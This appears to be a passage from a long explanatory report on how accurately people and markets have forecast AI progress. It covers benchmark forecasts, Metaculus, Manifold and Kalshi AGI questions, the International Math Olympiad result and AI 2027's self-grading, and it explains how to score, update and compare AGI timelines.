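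Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. One reason may be that the superforecasters also expected less progress in climate technology, where lower expectations proved more accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the experts predicted $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, against forecasts of 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts. Superforecasters seem to expect less technological change in general, which helps or hurts their accuracy depending on the technology.

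The institute also compared the participants with two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual participants beat neither, although they did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians showed weak signs of beating the no-change algorithm, but not the trend algorithm.

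The choice of questions somewhat favored the algorithms, because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The best score on MATH, by contrast, rose from 7% to 50% in the summer of 2022 because of a single system, Minerva. Still, the 169 participants were selected and motivated, and they mostly gained nothing by departing from trends, which is a reason to be cautious about doing so on a hunch.

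### Questions other than benchmarks

Most of the evidence is about benchmarks because their published scores make them convenient to forecast. A Metaculus tournament gives a broader picture of the same period. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned it in 2019. The tournament offered prize money and had 111 questions about AI progress, 69 of which had resolved by June 2023.

Open Philanthropy (2023) examined where each result fell in the distribution that Metaculus had predicted. If forecasters have no bias, the results should spread evenly from the bottom of the distribution to the top, and for all 69 questions together they did. But benchmark scores were higher than predicted, while computing power and the number of AI papers were lower. Economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were also slightly lower, but chance could explain that.

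The analysis gives reasons to doubt its own suggestion that AI does better on tests than forecasters expect and has less effect on the world. One of the measures of computing power was a list of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations and do little AI work. The number of papers published in a six-month window may depend mainly on when conferences set their deadlines. Nearly all these questions closed before ChatGPT and GPT-4 could have had much effect.

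Metaculus forecasters were less accurate on AI questions than on the site's numerical questions overall. They averaged 0.70 on AI questions, against 2.17 on all numerical questions, using a version of the log score that gives zero to a forecast that treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely. About 30% of their AI forecasts scored below zero. Accuracy didn't depend on whether a question looked less than one year or about two years ahead, or on how many people answered it, although every question had at least 25 people answering. When a forecast was too high, it was usually much too high, with the result falling below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th.

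Forecasts were more accurate on an earlier, smaller set of Metaculus questions. The forecasters included both AI safety experts and the site's best forecasters. Their average score was 1.77 on the 11 numerical questions that had resolved, with no sign of bias. Eleven questions are too few to show that the choice of forecasters explains the better result.

### Forecasts for 2025

By the end of 2024, forecasters had several years of surprises to learn from. AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, surveyed its readers on what would happen in 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the answers. Nearly three-quarters of the 421 respondents said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were not a representative sample of opinion.

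| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
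| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Forecasters underestimated the Cybench score by 20 points, partly because they thought companies would hesitate to publish high scores in hacking. They overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score by 7 points, and several argued that companies were training their models hard for that benchmark.

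The median FrontierMath forecast was very close to the final result, but partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. These errors offset each other when the two groups were combined.

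Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges contained it, which is excellent calibration, but for revenue only 58% did. Those percentages come from 906 ranges but only seven outcomes, so one surprising outcome makes many people's ranges miss together.

The revenue forecast was too low partly because it started from an outdated figure. The survey used OpenAI's August 2024 revenue of $4.7 billion, but by December the total was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold from the survey's figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for roughly 40% of the shortfall. Respondents also underestimated growth, as revenue rose 4.8-fold in the year.

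The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the danger from its models in three areas. Respondents put the chance of a rise at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They doubted that models would give much practical help to novices trying to make such weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The Brier score for the three forecasts is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time.

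The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, helped run the survey. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists three staff members who finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Even they overestimated progress on some benchmarks. The next round, which asks about 2026, closed on January 25 of that year.

### Too fast and too slow

*AI 2027* described faster progress than the survey's median respondent expected. Lifland said in a 2026 podcast interview (AXRP's *50*) that the scenario's pace was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. It is reasonable, then, to score the scenario as a forecast, although its authors never claimed that every detail was likely.

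AI Futures Project graded its own AI 2027 scenario in early 2026. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the predicted pace, so changes predicted to take a year were taking about 18 months. The figure varies with the averaging method. Weighting each category equally gives 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace, and AI Futures Project thinks this gives computing power too much influence on the mean and median.

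Some of the misses were large. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but they reached 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of in June, as predicted. The authors' estimate of how much AI speeds up research was also far below the scenario's, mainly because they had since decided that their starting estimate was too high. But OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. One author later commented on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and that valuation was about on track.

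METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace that the forecasters' model implied, but at 66% of the pace shown in their published graph, which contained an error.

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, by contrast, underestimated progress. Late in 2025, its median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, scored 33% soon after the survey closed on December 20, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

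A reader's comment under that report makes the miss look less dramatic. The test had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The previous leaders had solved only one each, but three different problems between them. With so few problems, a score of five is also consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The experts were clearly wrong about the score, but AI's programming ability may not have jumped as much as the score did.

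### Markets, forecasters and the Olympiad

The Olympiad question comes closest to a direct comparison of markets and forecasters, because so many people made numerical forecasts about it. On July 19, 2025, OpenAI claimed a gold-medal score for an experimental model (Willison, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, 2025). Two days later, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that its own system had scored 35 points out of 42, and in that case the Olympiad's coordinators had marked the solutions.

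The earliest of these forecasts came from two well-known writers on AI risk. In February 2022, Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Math Olympiad by 2025 at 8%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* quotes both and let people bet on who was right. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* covered only the 2025 contest. The last row of the table comes from a Manifold user's remark that real-money markets were near 30% while Manifold was near 70%.

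| Forecaster | Date | Probability of gold | Did it happen on the question's terms? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | February 2022 | 16% or more | Yes | 0.706 or less |
| Christiano | February 2022 | 8% | Yes | 0.846 |
| Tournament experts | October 2022 | 8.6% | Yes | 0.835 |
| Tournament superforecasters | October 2022 | 2.3% | Yes | 0.955 |
| Manifold, 52 traders | January 31, 2025 | 77% | Yes | 0.053 |
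| Manifold, 142 traders | About April 2025 | 69% | Yes | 0.096 |
| Manifold, 294 traders | July 1, 2025 | 44% | Yes | 0.314 |
| Real-money markets | April to June 2025 | About 30% | Apparently not | 0.090 |

The markets have much better scores, but they had far more information than the 2022 forecasters, including that a DeepMind system had reached silver-medal level in July 2024. A fair comparison would set the tournament against a market price from October 2022. The table shows only that, among the 2022 forecasts, Christiano, who knows AI well, gave almost the same probability as the tournament's experts, and Yudkowsky's probability was at least twice Christiano's.

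Manifold's price also became less accurate as the contest approached, falling from 77% to 44% while the number of traders rose more than fivefold. Traders were arguing about a test in which the leading language models had scored under 5% on the US qualifying olympiad. One replied that a newer model, Gemini 2.5, had scored about 25%. The two systems that reached gold were unreleased, so the traders were probably judging the companies' unreleased models by weaker public ones. The price of the older Manifold market jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement, according to a comment on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

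Struct lists 929 traders and $1 million in volume for the Polymarket contract, more than the three AGI contracts combined. The last trades priced "Yes" at 0.1 cents, which suggests that the contract settled as "No" even though two AI systems had reached gold-medal level. Its rules required confirmation from one of two outside competitions, one of which accepted only AIs that were open-source before the Olympiad began. Traders who had read the rules could have profited by buying "No" at 70 cents.

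Other questions with strict terms also had cautious forecasts. The median forecast for Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* was July 2026 in October 2024, and August 2026 after the 2025 results, when the question was still open. Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* stood at 12% a few days before the contest, though only nine people had traded. At least some forecasters saw that a secret system might win gold before any public one did. Before the contest, a trader on Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* suggested that a company might reach gold with a model that it released only months later.

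Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that both systems solved the same five problems, which was just enough for gold. None of the five was harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was far beyond anything it had managed. If one of the five had been harder, neither system would have won gold, and Manifold's 44% forecast would have looked better than its 77% forecast. The Olympiad result therefore can't show whether markets or panels forecast AI better.

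Broader studies of market accuracy don't establish how accurate markets are on AI questions. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) measured calibration on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that it varies with the subject, the time left before the contract settles and the size of the trades. Its most consistent result is that prices on political questions are too close to 50%. A forecaster can't assume the same of prices on AI questions, because the error differs from one subject to another.

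### Do forecasters always underestimate AI?

Forecasts of how society will respond to AI are the rarest kind, but a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the following five years adds a few. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a co-author of AI 2027, praises the 2021 scenario highly and lists its main errors. Kokotajlo expected AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025 and the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda, which didn't happen.

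The table sorts the main results from all these sources by the direction of the error.

| Kind of outcome | Forecasts too low or too late | About right | Forecasts too high or too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and contests | MATH, MMLU, QuALITY, the Olympiad, Cybench, OSWorld, LiveCodeBench Pro, Diplomacy | RE-Bench, FrontierMath | SWE-bench Verified |
| Inputs and real-world effects | AI companies' revenue, OpenAI's weapons-risk rating | Computing power in *AI 2027* | OpenAI's valuation, AI's speed-up of research, computing power and paper counts on Metaculus |
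| Public and government responses | Chip export controls | | Public concern, propaganda |

Underestimates clearly outnumber overestimates in the first row, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the sources overlap. Steinhardt and the tournament both scored forecasts of MATH and MMLU, so the same two jumps in language models count against several groups of forecasters. All the tests also depend on the same few companies' models, so a year of fast progress in those models makes nearly every forecast look too low.

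Accuracy depended as much on who made the forecast as on the subject. In Steinhardt's ranking, Hypermind's forecasters did worst on AI benchmarks, and the tournament's superforecasters, who are generalists, did second worst. AI Digest's readers, who already expected fast progress, were close to the actual results on most benchmarks, and *AI 2027* overshot. Bold public predictions can overshoot by much more. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics, during 2025, but no model did. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year, a prediction the same review grades as mostly false.

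The forecast errors in the second and third rows have no consistent direction. Revenue is the only large real-world quantity that even enthusiasts greatly underestimated, and the evidence for this is only two forecasts. The forecasts of public concern and export controls missed in opposite directions, and each concerns a single event.

These results are a reason to move a predicted benchmark date earlier if it came from a generalist panel or a feeling that progress must soon slow. There is much less reason to move a date that already extends a recent trend, because forecasters who expected fast progress in 2025 were about right on average. The past errors don't support a shift in either direction for milestones that depend on regulators or public opinion.

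None of this tests a forecast of AGI directly, and the tournament results showed no link between short-run accuracy and people's views on long-term risks. The tournament included one question about AGI that will resolve fairly soon, on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and domain experts at 9%.

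## How can a timeline be checked before the milestone arrives?

A milestone arrives only once, so a single forecast of its date can't show whether the forecaster is calibrated. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, says that older predictions are little help because people mostly made them informally, about vague targets, and nobody kept track of them. It cites an analysis of 95 AI timeline predictions in which the experts' dates looked just like those of non-experts and those of predictions that had already failed.

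A forecaster can still test parts of a timeline early, although each test is weaker than it first looks.

### Shorter questions

The RAND review recommends more forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones. A question that resolves within six months to two years gives feedback while the forecaster can still use it. But the review warns that someone who is well calibrated on whether an AI will pass 90% on a benchmark by a given year may still be badly calibrated on when AI will reach human level.

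The best evidence on whether short-run accuracy carries over to long-run forecasts comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their views on long-term risks to humanity. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If all 169 participants were in the comparison, chance could easily produce a correlation of up to about 0.15, so the comparison could have missed a weak link.

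Nobody can score opinions about long-term risk yet, so the institute could only check whether they correlated with forecasting accuracy. It found that accurate forecasters didn't share a particular view of the risk. That is some evidence against a strong link between accuracy and long-run judgement, since people with better long-run judgement would tend to lean towards the right answer. But the accuracy scores were a noisy measure of skill at forecasting AI. Many of the questions covered topics such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons, and the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations.

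The finding also concerns risks rather than dates. Benchmark questions test how well someone can predict the speed of AI progress, which mostly determines when a milestone arrives. They don't test predictions of how governments will respond or whether safety research will work, which determine the chance of an AI catastrophe. In the same tournament, superforecasters gave lower probabilities than experts both to the AI results that came true and to AGI by 2030, which is consistent with each group basing both answers on one view of the speed of progress. Benchmark accuracy is therefore probably better evidence about someone's milestone dates than about their views on risk, though this is an inference from a comparison of two groups. The next wave of tournament questions resolves in 2030, too late to help anyone choose between forecasts for 2027 and 2028. The institute hopes to compare accuracy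 over a few years with accuracy over five to eight at that point.

A short-term question is a good test of a timeline only if the chance of a yes is very different under that timeline than under the alternatives. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to fast progress, with AGI around 2029, and slow progress, with AGI around 2045. They think METR's 80% time horizon has an 80% chance of passing 8 hours by mid-2027 if progress is fast, and a 30% chance if it is slow. If the horizon passes 8 hours by then, the probability of fast progress rises to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.3), or 73%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 22%. If the two chances were 90% and 85% instead, a yes would raise the probability of fast progress only to 51%, and a no would lower it only to 40%. A question like that hardly tests the timeline, though it can still help to measure the forecaster's calibration.

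Forecasters should write these conditional probabilities down before they know the answer, because afterwards almost any result can seem to fit. They should also say which measurements count, since that choice can change the conclusion. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress and concluded that almost everyone, himself included, had expected too little. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. In November, Naam reached nearly the opposite conclusion because he compared forecasts with what AI does on research tasks inside companies.

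Both could be right about what they measured. Success on a company's own tasks is the more relevant test for a milestone such as the automated coder, which depends on whether the company could do without its engineers.

### Scoring the dates that have passed

Statisticians call an observation censored when they know only that something had not happened by the time they stopped looking. When a medical trial ends, for example, researchers know that the surviving patients lived at least that long, but not how much longer they will live. An AGI timeline is censored today in the same way, because we know only that AGI has not arrived yet.

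A censored forecast, meaning one whose milestone hasn't arrived yet, can still be scored. If the forecaster gave probability F(t) to arrival by today's date t, the log score so far is ln(1 − F(t)). Once the milestone arrives, the score becomes the log of the probability the forecaster gave to the period in which it arrived.

In a made-up example, two people forecast at the start of 2026 when a milestone will arrive. Dina gives 40% to 2026, 35% to 2027, 10% to 2028 and 15% to later or never. Erik gives those same outcomes 10%, 15%, 20% and 55%.

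| What has happened | Dina's log score | Erik's log score | Evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrival by the end of 2026 | ln 0.60 = −0.511 | ln 0.90 = −0.105 | Erik, 1.5 to 1 |
| No arrival by the end of 2027 | ln 0.25 = −1.386 | ln 0.75 = −0.288 | Erik, 3 to 1 |
| Arrival in 2027 | ln 0.35 = −1.050 | ln 0.15 = −1.897 | Dina, 2.3 to 1 |
| Arrival in 2028 | ln 0.10 = −2.303 | ln 0.20 = −1.609 | Erik, 2 to 1 |

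The last column is the ratio of the two probabilities. Someone who trusted Dina and Erik equally at the start should give Erik 60% of their trust and Dina 40% after a year without the milestone. Dina loses credibility because she put 40% on 2026, and revising her forecast afterward doesn't restore it.

She does need to revise it, though, because she has to reassign the probability she placed on 2026. Rescaling the rest gives her 35 ÷ 60, or 58%, for 2027, while Erik gets 15 ÷ 90, or 17%. They disagree about 2027 more than they did a year earlier, so we will learn more from 2027 than we did from 2026 about which of them to trust.

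Until the milestone arrives, the forecaster with the later date has the better score. Under logarithmic scoring, someone who says "never" gets a perfect zero every year until the milestone arrives, and then minus infinity. A sceptic's lead therefore means little unless you know its size. A forecaster whose median date passes without the milestone has lost ln 2, or about 0.69, the same as for giving 50% to any event that then fails to happen. That is evidence of only 2 to 1 in favour of "never". The Decoder once reported that Metaculus forecasters expected a weak form of human-like AI in January 2026. The question was still open after that month, which on its own is only weak evidence against their forecast.

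The log score also gives no credit for a near miss. If the milestone arrives on January 2, 2028, Dina is scored on her 10% for 2028, although she gave 35% to 2027. One remedy is to give a Brier score to her probability that the milestone will have arrived by the end of each month, then add up the scores. A forecast that is off by a few weeks then loses points on only one or two of those dates.

Scorers also have to account for publication delays when they choose the censoring date. If METR takes two months to publish a result, the lack of a published result in December shows only that no model had reached the milestone by about October.

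### How a forecast should move

The probability that a milestone arrives by a fixed date should not drift in a predictable direction. A forecaster who expects, on average, to give a higher probability next month already has a reason to give it now. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might give next month, weighted by how likely each one is.

The probability that a milestone arrives by a fixed date falls as time passes without it. Suppose a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving within two years, with a 29.3% chance in each year if it hasn't already arrived. After one year without it, only one year remains, so the probability drops to 29.3%. But there was also a 29.3% chance that it would arrive in the first year, which would raise the probability to 100%. The average is 0.293 × 100% + 0.707 × 29.3%, which is still 50%. A test of forecasters for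 drift therefore has to include the milestones that arrived, because good forecasts will seem to drift down if only open questions are counted.

A forecaster who revises a timeline several times in the same direction may be reacting too slowly. This is weak evidence, because if earlier and later revisions are equally likely, four in a row will go the same way one time in eight. Other forecasters' revisions don't add much evidence. FutureSearch found that forecasters mostly moved their timelines later in 2025 and then all moved them earlier in early 2026, but they were probably reacting to the same two batches of news.

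The same rule applies to the long shift towards earlier AGI dates, which the RAND review treats as one of the more robust signals available. In the largest survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in one year. A reader who expects the next survey to give an even earlier date should adopt that date now. If the researchers' dates keep getting earlier, either they keep getting surprising news or they were slow to absorb the old news, and the survey alone isn't enough to tell which.

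A forecast can also move too much. If p is the forecast probability, p(1 − p) measures how uncertain the outcome is. When p has no predictable drift, its squared changes add up, on average, to the fall in p(1 − p). The squared changes in a forecast that starts at 50% should therefore total about 0.25 by the time the question resolves. Each swing between 40% and 60% adds 0.04, so a forecaster who keeps swinging between them reaches that total in about six swings without having learned anything.

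The median date should move later as time passes without the milestone. If the original forecast gave a probability F(t) of arrival by time t, and the milestone hasn't arrived by then, the new median is the date at which the original cumulative curve reaches (1 + F(t)) ÷ 2. If the daily chance of arrival, given that the milestone hasn't arrived yet, is constant, the median moves one day later per day. The median moves more slowly if that chance is rising, as when a forecaster expects a trend to reach its target around a certain date, and faster if it is falling.

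### The Metaculus median

In January 2020, a Metaculus user called Anthony opened the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, which defines "weakly general" by a set of tests. The table shows how the forecast has moved since August 2025.

| Date of forecast | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Days until median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 31, 2025 | January 9, 2026 | April 19, 2027 | June 5, 2030 | 596 |
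| October 30, 2025 | | October 17, 2027 | | 717 |
| June 20, 2026 | November 11, 2026 | June 23, 2028 | March 2032 | 734 |
| July 26, 2026 | | August 23, 2028 | | 759 |
| October 26, 2026 | September 23, 2026 | September 3, 2027 | November 1, 2029 | 312 |

In the 329 days between August 2025 and July 2026, the median moved 492 days later. With a constant daily chance of arrival, waiting alone would have moved it 329 days. Forecasters seem to have moved it the other 163 days because they had become more pessimistic about AI progress.

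But the August forecast didn't imply a constant chance. If we assume a steady rate between each pair of quartiles, the chance of arrival was about 2.6% a month from January 2026 to April 2027, and 1.8% a month from then until June 2030. About 37% of the probability fell before July 26, 2026. Rescaling the rest puts the median in May 2029, 759 days later than the original. The actual July median was nearly nine months earlier than that, so judged against the August forecast, the news had slightly favoured faster progress.

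Three months later, the Metaculus median was September 3, 2027, almost a year earlier than in July. This may be because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra in between. Over the full 14 months, the median shifted later by only 137 days.

The October forecast's lower quartile was already more than a month in the past, so over a quarter of the probability was on dates that had gone by. Some forecasters may have thought that an existing system already met the terms and that the question would resolve to an earlier date. Others had probably just not updated. If all of the expired probability came from forecasters who hadn't updated, it should be removed, which moves the median to about September 2028, a year later than the published one.

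The fixed-date probability is less confusing. Using the same method, the chance of arrival by November 1, 2029 was just over 70% in August 2025 and about 61% in the forecast that Metaculus showed in June 2026. In October it was 75%, or about 65% without the expired dates. The passage of time alone would have cut the August figure to roughly 51%. Both October figures are higher, so forecasters had on balance become more optimistic about the speed of AI, even though the median date was later than when they started.

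Metaculus also has a question on a more demanding "general AI". Between October 2025 and June 2026, its median moved four months earlier, from June 2033 to February 2033, while the median for weakly general AI moved eight months later. Forecasters evidently didn't think AI progress as a whole was slowing. By late October 2026, the median for general AI was November 2030.

### When a forecaster changes the date

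Moving a forecast to a later date doesn't prove that the original forecast failed, though people often treat it as proof. In late 2025 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims that AGI is near, pointed to Kokotajlo's later dates in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* as evidence that AGI in 2027 had been a fantasy. The RAND review puts Kokotajlo's shift at roughly three years, from about 2027 to about 2030. *AI 2027* had come out in April 2025, so the passage of time could explain only a small part of that shift, and Marcus was right that Kokotajlo had changed his mind. But nobody could score the original date yet, because 2027 hadn't arrived.

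In November 2026, Kokotajlo wrote that an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI improving AI) would be happening "in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones. These dates refer to somewhat different milestones, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, the forecast went out to 2030 and back to 2027, which looks more like moving too much than repeatedly getting later.

Zvi had a different complaint about the forecasters who moved earlier that month because of METR's report on Anthropic. He asked, "What did you expect a METR report from inside Anthropic to say?" A forecaster can answer that in advance with numbers. Suppose they put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at 30%. They also see a 60% chance that the report will show a large speed-up, which would raise their forecast to 45%, and a 40% chance that it won't, which would lower it to 20%. Their expected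 forecast after the report is 0.6 × 45% + 0.4 × 20%, or 35%, so they should move to 35% before it comes out.

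## Do the forecaster and the market mean the same event?

In October 2026 the median date on Metaculus for the first "general AI system" was November 2030. A few months earlier, the median expert on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, had given AGI a median date of 2050, assuming it arrives this century. A median of 2038 would seem much too late to the Metaculus forecasters and much too early to the LEAP experts. But some of the twenty-year gap exists because the two groups answered different questions.

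Other AGI questions differ just as much. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* is an early version of the site's question on "weakly general" AI. Manifold's *AGI When?* is about a demanding Turing test, in which judges try to tell an AI from people in conversation. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* shows a Kalshi contract that pays if any company announces AGI, while Kalshi's other AGI contract requires the announcement to come from OpenAI.

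| Question | What has to happen | Who decides | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes a Turing test, a test of ambiguous sentences and SAT mathematics, and learns the video game Montezuma's Revenge | The question's author and two experts he picks, if there is a dispute | Median September 2027 (October 2026) |
| Metaculus, general AI | One system passes a two-hour Turing test, assembles a model car, and scores at least 90% on exam questions and on programming problems | Metaculus administrators judge the Turing test | Median November 2030 (October 2026) |
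| Manifold, Turing test | An AI exists that can pass a long Turing test with judges trying to expose it | Manifold, under draft criteria | Mean 2038 (March 2026) |
| LEAP, AGI | A commercial AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | More than half of LEAP's panelists | 80% before 2100; median 2050 if so (spring 2026) |
| Kalshi, any company | A company announces that it has achieved AGI | Kalshi, from company statements and news reports | 64% before 2029 (June 2026) |
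| Kalshi, OpenAI only | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | Kalshi, from OpenAI's statements | 44% before 2030 (undated) |

### Which event is harder?

One question is strictly harder than another if every outcome that settles it as "yes" also settles the other as "yes", so its probability by a given date can't be higher. The two Kalshi contracts are the only clear case in the table, because an announcement by OpenAI is also an announcement by a company. PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) gives 57% for any company before 2030, as of March 28, against 44% for OpenAI alone. If the two prices date from about the same time, they imply a 13% chance that another company would announce AGI by then and OpenAI would not. The prices are rough, though. The same listing had 51% for an announcement before April 2028 and 48%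 for one before July 2028, even though the later deadline can't have a lower probability.

Metaculus's general question is almost a harder version of Manifold's. Both involve a long Turing test, but Metaculus also requires exam scores, programming scores and an assembly task. According to Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised*, the system must be able to follow written instructions to assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari, or something equivalent. A forecaster who cares only about office work could reasonably expect AI to do all of it years before a robot builds the model car.

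A system could meet the criteria for the general question and fail those for the weakly general one, even though the weakly general question sounds easier. The weak criteria require that the training data include fewer than ten SAT exams and that the system explore all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play. Developers might train a far more capable system on hundreds of old exams and never test it on the game.

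Metaculus forecasters also expect about 28 months between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI. Adding 28 months to September 2027, their median for weakly general AI, gives January 2030, ten months before their median for general AI. If the weakly general forecast excludes dates that have already passed, the result is January 2031, two months after the general AI median. Medians don't add exactly, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, so it means little which of the two comes first. But forecasters seem to expect superintelligence at about the same time as "general" AI, which makes more sense if the model car requirement is what delays the forecast for general AI.

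LEAP's milestone is neither strictly harder nor strictly easier than Metaculus's. For LEAP, an AI has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI that met this standard but couldn't control a robot would count only for LEAP, while one that passed Metaculus's tests but was a poor accountant would count only for Metaculus. The institute's own post also gives a second version of the milestone in a footnote, which describes it as beating "the top human performance" on most non-physical work, a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

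### Who decides that it has happened?

The Kalshi contracts don't require any capability. Under the any-company rules, a company must explicitly say that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI, and phrases such as "AGI-level" don't count. OpenAI's president launched GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era", which probably didn't qualify. A slightly different sentence could have settled the contract without any change to the model.

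The OpenAI contract's official name is clearer than the one many traders see. *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024), a record kept by the US derivatives regulator, the CFTC, lists it as "Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?", while Solflare lists it as "When will OpenAI achieve AGI?"

Developers' statements can matter on Metaculus too. In its early wording, the weakly general question could resolve without a demonstration if developers made a "confident credible statement" that an existing system met the criteria. The arrival date would be the day the public first learned of the system and its capabilities, so a ruling in 2027 could produce a date in 2026. This may explain some of the dates in the Metaculus forecast that have already passed.

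On Manifold, one trader sold their shares after deciding the Turing-test question was flawed. Someone has to organise the test, and someone has to build a leading model that will pretend to be human, which AI companies train their models not to do. The question strictly requires only an AI that could pass, but it's hard to see how Manifold would establish that without a test. In a published experiment, participants had already picked GPT-4.5 as the real person 73% of the time, but the conversations lasted only five minutes, and traders mostly thought that test was too easy to count.

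Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters, chose a Turing-test definition. Judges might still be able to tell an AI from a human long after it had become extremely valuable, so the group told members to read the definition "in spirit". This probably brought the forecasts closer to what readers care about, but each member had to decide what "in spirit" meant.

A market's creator may leave before settling how it will resolve. The user who wrote a series of markets, including Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, deleted their account without leaving settled criteria. Another user suggested copying the Turing-test market. But according to a comment on Manifold, many traders seemed to have bet "No" because they thought the creator wouldn't accept any Turing test as sufficient. The rival standard was an AI that could replace a remote worker. Until someone settled the criteria, traders in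 the same market were betting on different events.

### Is the number conditional?

LEAP asked for the probability that AGI arrives before 2100, and then for the date if it does. The median expert gave 80%, with a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, all assuming arrival before 2100. To compare these dates with a forecast that allows for AGI never arriving, multiply:

P(AGI by year t) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by year t, given AGI before 2100).

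The unconditional probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. The experts' conditional probability is 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so straight-line interpolation puts their unconditional median at about 2057. Their unconditional chance of AGI by 2039 is 0.8 × 25%, or 20%. Superforecasters also gave the condition an 80% chance, and their conditional median is 2047. If their curve rises at the same rate as the experts', their unconditional median is about 2054.

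These dates are approximate, partly because the median probability and the median date may come from different people. In a hypothetical panel of three, Anna gives AGI a 95% chance this century and a conditional median of 2035, Bo gives 80% and 2050, and Cy gives 50% and 2070. If each of their curves rises at the rate used above, their unconditional medians are about 2037, 2057 and 2100, so the panel's median is 2057. If Anna and Cy swap dates, the published figures are still 80% and 2050, but the unconditional medians become 2072, 2057 and 2065, and the panel's median is 2065.

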